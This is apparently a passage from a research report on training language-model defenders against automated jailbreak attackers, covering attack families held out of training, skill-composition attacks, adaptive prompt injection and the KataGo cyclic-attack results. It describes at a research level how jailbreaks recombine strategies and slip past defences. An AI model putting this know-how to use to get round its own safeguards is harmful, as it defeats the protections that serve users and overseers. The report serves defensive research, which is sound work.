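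Skye and Eam say that Anvil also designs better safeguards, but the roadmap reports only the search. The search beat the best human result on at least seven of the eight questions for every generation of classifier, so it still worked against newer classifiers. If finding an attack takes a day or two, retraining and checking for side effects may become the slowest part of the loop.

Before retraining the defender on a new class of attack, the trainer should measure the attack success rate (ASR) to see how well the defender handles attacks it hasn't trained on. The trainer should also set some of the attacks aside to check later whether the defender has forgotten how to resist them.

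### How this step goes wrong

Four problems can produce the same falling ASR on the current attacker's attacks, so each needs its own check:

| Problem | How it shows | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Rising over-refusal | The defender answers fewer harmless requests of every style | Add harmless requests or raise the reward for helping |
| Learning surface marks | It refuses harmless requests in the style of one attack family, but answers the same harmful goals in another style | Match harmless requests to that family |
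| Forgetting | Saved attacks that an earlier checkpoint blocked work again | Replay attacks from that family |
| Overfitting to a late, narrow attacker | ASR falls for the newest attacker but not for separately trained ones | Rebalance the families or go back to an earlier attacker |

To test the effect of a narrow source of attacks, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a second defender in the same way but used attacks from PAIR instead of their attacker's rewrites. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores a refusal as zero and other replies by how specific and convincing they are. On requests from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset, the score for PAIR attacks fell by 87%, but the score for PAP attacks, which use persuasion techniques, rose by 1%. Averaged over five attack methods and two datasets, the score fell by 29%, compared with 43% for the defender trained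 on the attacker's rewrites.

This shows that the source of the attacks matters, but not that diversity made the difference. They did not measure how varied either set was, and their attacker used mostly fictional framings, which may have more in common with the test attacks.

Two more rounds of co-training increased the original defender's average reduction from 43% to 76%, though the paper reports over-refusal only after the first round. Over the three rounds, the attacker's StrongREJECT score fell from 0.47 to 0.22, because more of its attacks drew vague or unconvincing replies. Its ASR rose from 51% to 76% over the same period, so ASR alone would have wrongly suggested that the defender was getting worse.

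## Which defences hold against attack families they were not trained on

A defender usually learns to resist the attacker it trained against, which *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* notes is to be expected. Very few co-training studies have run the harder test, using an attack family that neither model met in training. In the closest one, a defender trained on two published jailbreak methods also resisted most attacks from methods held out of training. But no one has yet compared two defenders whose attackers were equally strong and differed only in variety, so it is unclear how much of this resistance comes from diversity.

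### Training on two jailbreak methods and testing on others

*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSafety, a system that keeps much of its knowledge about attacks outside the models. Its attacker, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, uses a library of skills. Each skill consists of a short program that rewrites a request and a description of the strategy behind it. For each harmful goal, the attacker receives two skills and the results of applying them, then writes its own attack.

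The defender, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, reads the prompt and the two most similar attacks from a memory of earlier ones. It then writes a short note and never answers the user itself. In "steer" mode, the note goes in front of the prompt, and a larger model with frozen weights reads both and replies. In "guard" mode, a note that warns of an attack blocks the prompt. The attacker and defender take turns training with GRPO over four rounds.

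The training skills came from two published methods, GPTFuzzer and CodeAttack. Zhang, Li and colleagues kept the skills from thirteen other methods out of this training. They also tested the defender on attacks from Jailbreak-R1, the attacker that plans before it writes. The table shows ASR in steer mode, as a share of attacks:

| Source of the attacks | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
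| The two training methods | 13.3% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Held-out library | 6.2% | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 14.8% | 17.9% | 21.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1, with TriPlay-RL as the defence | 24.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |

All the attacks in the first, third and fourth rows had worked on the undefended model, so ASR there started at 100%. The defence clearly helps against unfamiliar attacks, and it beats TriPlay-RL, the co-training method with a third model as evaluator. But on the two Llama models, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded at least five times as often as the attack methods used in training. Training on an attack family still helped a great deal. When Zhang, Li and colleagues later trained on the held-out skills as well, ASR on those methods fell from 12.5% to 2.3% for the 70B model.

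The held-out methods may also be less new than their names suggest. QueryAttack, which was held out, puts the request into a structured query language, much as CodeAttack, which was not held out, puts it into a code-completion task. Grouping attacks by mechanism might well place both in the same family. Held-out attacks may also have leaked through the defender's memory, which started with prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that covers many tactics. The defender could have looked up an attack from a held-out family even if its attacker had never written one.

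In guard mode, the defender blocked 98% to 99% of the Jailbreak-R1 attacks, compared with 61% to 87% for Qwen3Guard, a larger safety classifier. It also let through every harmless mathematics question and all but about three of 570 multiple-choice questions. These are easy cases, because school mathematics problems look nothing like jailbreaks and the harmless training examples came from the same mathematics collection. Nobody tested the guard on harmless stories or role play. In one published example, the defender recommended refusal partly because the prompt resembled known attacks that use role play and hypothetical scenarios. A defender that relies on such resemblance would catch many unfamiliar jailbreaks, but it would also block many harmless requests from novelists.

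Adding the new attacks to the memory, with no further training, reduced Jailbreak-R1's attack success rate from 14.8% to 4.3% on the 4B model, but only from 21.7% to 19.9% on the 70B model. This is an easy way to patch a known weakness, but it doesn't test the defender on unseen attacks, because the new attacks are already in its memory.

### Are new jailbreaks made of old parts?

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues (2025) propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine known skills, which would make training on those skills more sensible. They extracted skills from 32 papers on attacks, reduced them to a smaller dictionary of basic skills, and found that they could describe later attacks as combinations of a few earlier skills. The descriptions improved as the dictionary grew. They then trained models on many combinations of skills and report better resistance to unseen attacks with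 little over-refusal. They also report that the range of skills covered mattered, as well as the number of training examples.

If this is right, a defender needs to be trained only on the parts that future jailbreaks are built from, not on every jailbreak. But a large enough dictionary of parts can describe almost any attack after the fact, and a description such as "fiction plus a change of format" may leave out whatever made the attack work. Iyer and colleagues found that about a fifth of newly reported attacks did not fit any entry in their taxonomy. Some of those could still be combinations of existing entries, but probably not all.

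Twenty attack skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a defender trained on some combinations has to generalise to the rest. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* models a game in which an attacker combines skills to hide a harmful intent, and finds that the attacker has inherent advantages.

EvoSafety uses combinations too. Before reinforcement learning, its attacker imitates 20,000 examples built from pairs of GPTFuzzer skills that GPT-4.1 merged. After training, the attacker's average success rate on five target models was 92.8% with the training skills and 84.6% with skills it had never seen. Its variety therefore comes largely from the skill library, and a trainer can widen it by adding skills. This also makes leaks easy, because the attacker can start using a reserved skill once it is in the library.

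A test of this idea can hold out either a combination of strategies or a single strategy. Suppose the defender has trained on attacks that combine fiction with code and authority with role play. An attack that combines fiction with role play is new to the defender, but both of its strategies are familiar. An attack that relies on a strategy outside the library is unfamiliar in a different way, and success against the first kind of attack is only weak evidence of success against the second.

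### Defences that generalise from very little variety

Some defences do well on unfamiliar families without any variety in training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, and learns how much to scale each one. The standard version trains on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and strings found by GCG. Three further versions each train on only one of these, with all other settings unchanged:

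| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected, average | Harmless requests passed | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| GCG strings only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

The first version's training included no jailbreaks, so every jailbreak family in the test was new to it. It did about as well as the version trained on all three, so adding variety made no visible difference.

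One possible explanation is that the original model already recognises most harmful requests, even in disguise, and only needs a stronger tendency to refuse them. Rescaling a few attention heads might do that without teaching the model anything about particular attacks. Full co-training changes far more of the model, which gives it more room to learn surface features of the training attacks. That would fit with Markasserithodi and colleagues' result, in which a defender trained on PAIR attacks gained nothing against persuasion. The averages in the table could also hide a poor result against one attack family. Still, a trainer should include plain harmful requests as a baseline, because otherwise they could wrongly credit the attacker for a gain on unseen families.

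The prompt-leakage detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* also generalised almost perfectly to held-out methods and raised no false alarms. But its harmless test prompts came from the same pool as its harmless training prompts, so it may be using some general difference between that pool and the attacks.

An adaptive attacker is a tougher test than a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that such attackers can break many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. *SecPO* (2026) reports one of the better results. Its method predicts how an ideal model would respond to a document containing an injection, trains the real model to respond that way, and combines this with adversarial training. Under what the paper calls the strongest current adaptive attack, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 8.8%, compared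 with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defended model.

The SecPO model also resisted adaptive injections hidden in images, although its training did not target them. This is evidence from a new attack surface, which is rarer than evidence from new prompts. The comparison with Meta-SecAlign is between two finished models, so it doesn't separate the effect of adversarial training from the effects of the new loss or the starting model.

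### Nine rounds of adversarial training in Go

Go-playing programs are the clearest warning about repeated adversarial training. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays at a superhuman level, but in 2022 researchers trained an adversary that beat it in 97% of games. The adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo with the cyclic attack, in which it lures KataGo into a position where a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones is about to be captured, and KataGo does not detect the threat.

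KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that this gradually made KataGo immune to the original adversary, but a fine-tuned version of that adversary could beat it again. Fine-tuning took more compute for each gain in win rate than training the original adversary had, so it seemed possible that much more adversarial training would eventually make attacks infeasible.

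Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested versions of KataGo with more than twice as much of this training. They also ran nine rounds of their own, which were closer to the co-training this report covers. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved defender. Their third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, to test whether the convolutional architecture caused the vulnerability.

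The table shows how newly trained adversaries performed. "Visits" measures how much the defending program searches before each move, and KataGo needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
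| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the run | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained, cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, fine-tuned | 65,536 | 78% |

The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. The defence made attacks harder, since this adversary hardly ever won when the defender searched more deeply. But the last adversary of the run, which trained for longer, won 42% of its games even when the defender used its deepest search.

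Forgetting can't explain the failure, because the final defender beat all eight earlier adversaries and its training data still included games from every round. Each new defender also beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. These results would look excellent in a co-training run for language models, but they didn't show the weakness, which only a newly trained attacker revealed.

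Most of the successful attacks belonged to a known family. They were cyclic attacks in which the ring, or the stones inside it, had a slightly different size or shape. Tseng and colleagues say that people barely notice these differences and can defend against all the variants in the same way, whereas KataGo seems to have learned each variant separately. A language model could similarly block the fictional framings it saw in training and fail on a new one. Including every listed family in training therefore does not guarantee robustness to any of them.

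The attackers in this experiment also varied little. Each adversary started from the previous one, and all nine rounds produced cyclic attacks. The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, emerged when Tseng and colleagues instead restarted training from an early checkpoint of the original adversary to encourage exploration. The same kind of restart also produced the separately trained cyclic adversary, so it doesn't always lead to a new strategy, but it takes little enough compute to be worth trying.

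Tseng and colleagues say two things are missing, diversity in training and defences that generalise efficiently. They think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, because stopping any fixed attack took little compute. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. They suggest faster attack algorithms and population methods such as PSRO, but did not test either.

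It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. KataGo learned Go almost entirely by playing itself, so it may never have needed the concept of a ring-shaped group. A language model starts from a huge amount of human text and already has concepts such as fiction and deception, which should help it generalise. But Go has a small set of legal moves and a clear winner, and a robust player doesn't have to give up playing strength, while a language model faces a far larger range of attacks and also has to remain helpful. Tseng and colleagues conclude that open-ended applications will probably be harder.

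### When resisting one attack makes another easier

The problem of unseen attacks arose earlier in research on image classifiers, where an attack makes small changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. An ℓ∞ attack limits the change to any one pixel but can alter every pixel slightly, while an ℓ1 attack limits the total change but can concentrate it on a few pixels. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced four new attacks and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks absent from training.

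Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that a classifier sometimes can't resist every kind of attack, even if it trains on all of them. Their example has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, usually matches the class, and many weak features each lean very slightly towards it.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with an average of +0.02 in the positive class and −0.02 in the negative class, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then averages +200 or −200, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum gives the right class about 98% of the time. The two attacks affect the evidence differently:

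| Attack | Strong feature | Sum of the weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.04 on every feature (ℓ∞) | Keeps its sign | Moves by up to 400, from +200 to −200 |
| Up to 2 in total (ℓ1) | Can flip from +1 to −1 | Moves by at most 2 |

A classifier that uses the strong feature resists the ℓ∞ attack but fails against the ℓ1 attack, and one that uses the sum resists only the ℓ1 attack. Combining the two doesn't help, because an input with a strong feature of +1 and a sum of about −200 could be a positive example after an ℓ∞ attack or a negative example after an ℓ1 attack, and nothing in the input distinguishes these cases. Tramèr and Boneh show that every classifier has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than guessing.

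The trade-off on real images was milder. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks was right 71.0% of the time under that attack, but only 16.4% of the time when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 for each image. Training on both kinds raised the latter figure by almost 45 points, to 61.1%. That is about five points below the 66.2% it could have reached without any trade-off, which is the accuracy of a network trained and tested on ℓ1 attacks alone.

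On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the results were worse. A network trained on three kinds of attack resisted only about half of all attacks. This was partly because the training attacks used the network's gradients to decide which pixels to change, and the network learned to make those gradients useless. The training attacks then failed, but attacks that didn't need gradients still worked. An attacker model that never finds a certain weakness can similarly mislead the trainer about how robust the defender is.

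Tramèr and Boneh also tested attacks that combine two types. On MNIST, a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks and on small rotations and shifts was right 83.8% of the time when the attacker chose one or the other. When the attacker could mix a weaker version of each, accuracy fell to 62.6%. On CIFAR10, it fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

This last result probably carries over best to language models, because attackers can easily combine strategies in one message. A test that covers fiction and code separately may overestimate how well the defender resists a story that contains code. The final test should therefore include some combinations of families, both familiar and reserved.

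The proof itself applies less directly to language models. An image classifier has to choose between two labels, and each attack pushes it towards the wrong one. A language model can correctly refuse any harmful request, whichever attack family it belongs to, so resisting fiction attacks doesn't have to conflict with resisting code attacks. But blocking more families may mean refusing more harmless requests, because no defender can help a thriller writer and refuse a criminal who sends exactly the same text. The results for AttentionSwitch show no such increase when the training data widen from one family to three, but over-refusal was already about 10% in every version.

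### A stronger attacker, more data or more refusals

When a defender trained against a varied attacker does better on unseen attacks, variety is only one of the possible reasons. The varied attacker may also be stronger, the defender may have trained on more examples, or it may simply refuse more often. The table shows which of these explanations each comparison excludes:

| Comparison | Stronger attacker | More data | More refusals |
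|---|---|---|---|
| DiveR-CT and the curiosity method | Largely excluded | | |
| GFlowNet and other attackers | | Excluded | |
| Co-evolving and fixed attackers in AgentSafeEvo | | Partly excluded | Excluded on one benchmark |
| EvoSafety and other defences | | | |

None of these studies rules out all three. Zhao and colleagues come closest to separating variety from strength, because their two attackers succeeded equally often, though only against a small, fixed target. Lee and colleagues gave each defender the same number of attacks, but the attackers differed greatly in strength.

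In AgentSafeEvo, fresh examples alone can't explain the advantage of co-evolution, because the fixed attacker also wrote new tasks. A stronger attacker could explain it, since the attacker's success rate against the untrained defender rose from 56% to 93% during co-evolution. Wang, Wen and colleagues trained on six categories of attack and held none out for testing.

Their results on AgentDojo do argue against over-refusal:

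| Defender | ASR | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.2% | 53.6% |
| Fixed attacker | 6.7% | 61.4% |
| Co-evolving attacker, with weighting | 6.2% | 66.5% |

The agent completed more tasks, which it would not have done by refusing everything suspicious. However, nearly all of the fall in ASR came from training against the fixed attacker. On AgentHarm, where the tasks themselves are harmful, the harm score fell from 50.4 to 30.0 with the fixed attacker and to 6.5 with the co-evolving one. Co-evolution made a much larger difference there, but refusing is the right response to those tasks, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent has become too cautious.

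EvoSafety's comparisons don't rule out any of the three explanations. Removing the skill library lowered the attacker's success rate from 98–100% to 47–74%, so the library clearly makes the attacker stronger. Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't train a defender against the attacker without skills, so we don't know how much the library helped the defence, or whether it helped by making the attacker stronger or by making its attacks more varied.

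Some evidence suggests that a stronger attacker alone isn't enough. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced their 7B attacker with a stronger 14B one, the defender improved a lot on WildJailbreak but hardly at all on DAN, though either the seeds or the test could explain that. A direct comparison would need attackers matched for strength, which saved checkpoints could supply. In Tava's first run, the attacker at round 4 succeeded on its first attempt for 42% of the development goals and had an ADR of 1.08. In the second run, the attacker at round 12 succeeded on its first attempt for 58% and had an ADR of 0.61. These two attackers are fairly close in strength but differ greatly in how spread out their attacks are.

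A trainer could collect the same number of successful attacks from each of the two attacker checkpoints, train one copy of the same defender on each set, and add the same harmless requests to both. Training a third copy on plain harmful requests only would also make sense. Ideally, the attackers should differ in their effective number of families as well as in ADR, since ADR partly reflects wording and length. If the copy trained on varied attacks resisted families held out of training better while answering as many harmless requests, variety would be the most likely reason.

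*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) shows a good way to choose which attacks to hold out of training. It uses twelve jailbreaks, of which six wrap a template around the request and six rewrite the request itself. The defence trains on five of the template attacks. The test adds the sixth, whose structure differs most from the others, and all six rewriting attacks. This is much stricter than holding out seven of the twelve at random, which would probably leave close relatives of every test attack in the training set.

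### What each design has been tested on

The next table puts the designs from earlier sections side by side. An empty cell means that no such test has turned up.

| Design | Tested with language models | Tested on unseen families | Compared at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker rewarded only for success | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Partly, on DAN | |
| Novelty reward or GFlowNet | Zhao and colleagues; Lee and colleagues; Yun and colleagues | | Nearly, by Yun and colleagues |
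| Archive | Samvelyan and colleagues | | |
| Past checkpoints | Wang, Li and colleagues; CoER | | |
| League with exploiters | | | |
| Several defenders | Wallace and colleagues | | |
| Skill composition | Zhang, Li and colleagues; Dabas and colleagues | Yes, in both studies | |

For most of the empty cells in the third column, there is a related experiment that did not isolate a held-out attack family. The new search against the defender trained on Rainbow Teaming's archives used the same ten styles as the training attacks. ARLAS and CoER trained agents against past checkpoints, then tested them on outside benchmarks that did not separate familiar families from unfamiliar ones. GPT-5.6 was tested on an entirely new domain, but not on a held-out family. In robotics, Vinitsky and colleagues found that training against several adversaries helped with physical conditions absent from training.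 That is a reason to expect something similar here, but the experiment is still needed.

The last column is almost empty because the designs use compute so differently. A population needs more attacker training, an archive needs repeated scoring, and a group of defenders needs several models in memory. Yun and colleagues come nearest to a fair comparison, because retraining the target added very little to the compute an ordinary GFlowNet uses.

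EvoSafety estimates its compute use instead of reporting a matched run. It assumes that updating a model takes twice as much compute as generating text with it, for the same number of parameters and tokens. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter target writes a 500-token reply and a 3-billion-parameter defender writes a 50-token note. Training the target directly takes 8 × 500 = 4,000 units of compute to generate the reply and 8,000 to update the weights, or 12,000 in total. With EvoSafety, the target only generates its reply (4,000 units), and generating the note and updating the defender take another 450, so the defence phase needs about 37% as much compute. A trainer could use the difference for more attackers or more rounds, but nobody has yet tested whether that would produce a defender that holds up better against unseen attack families.
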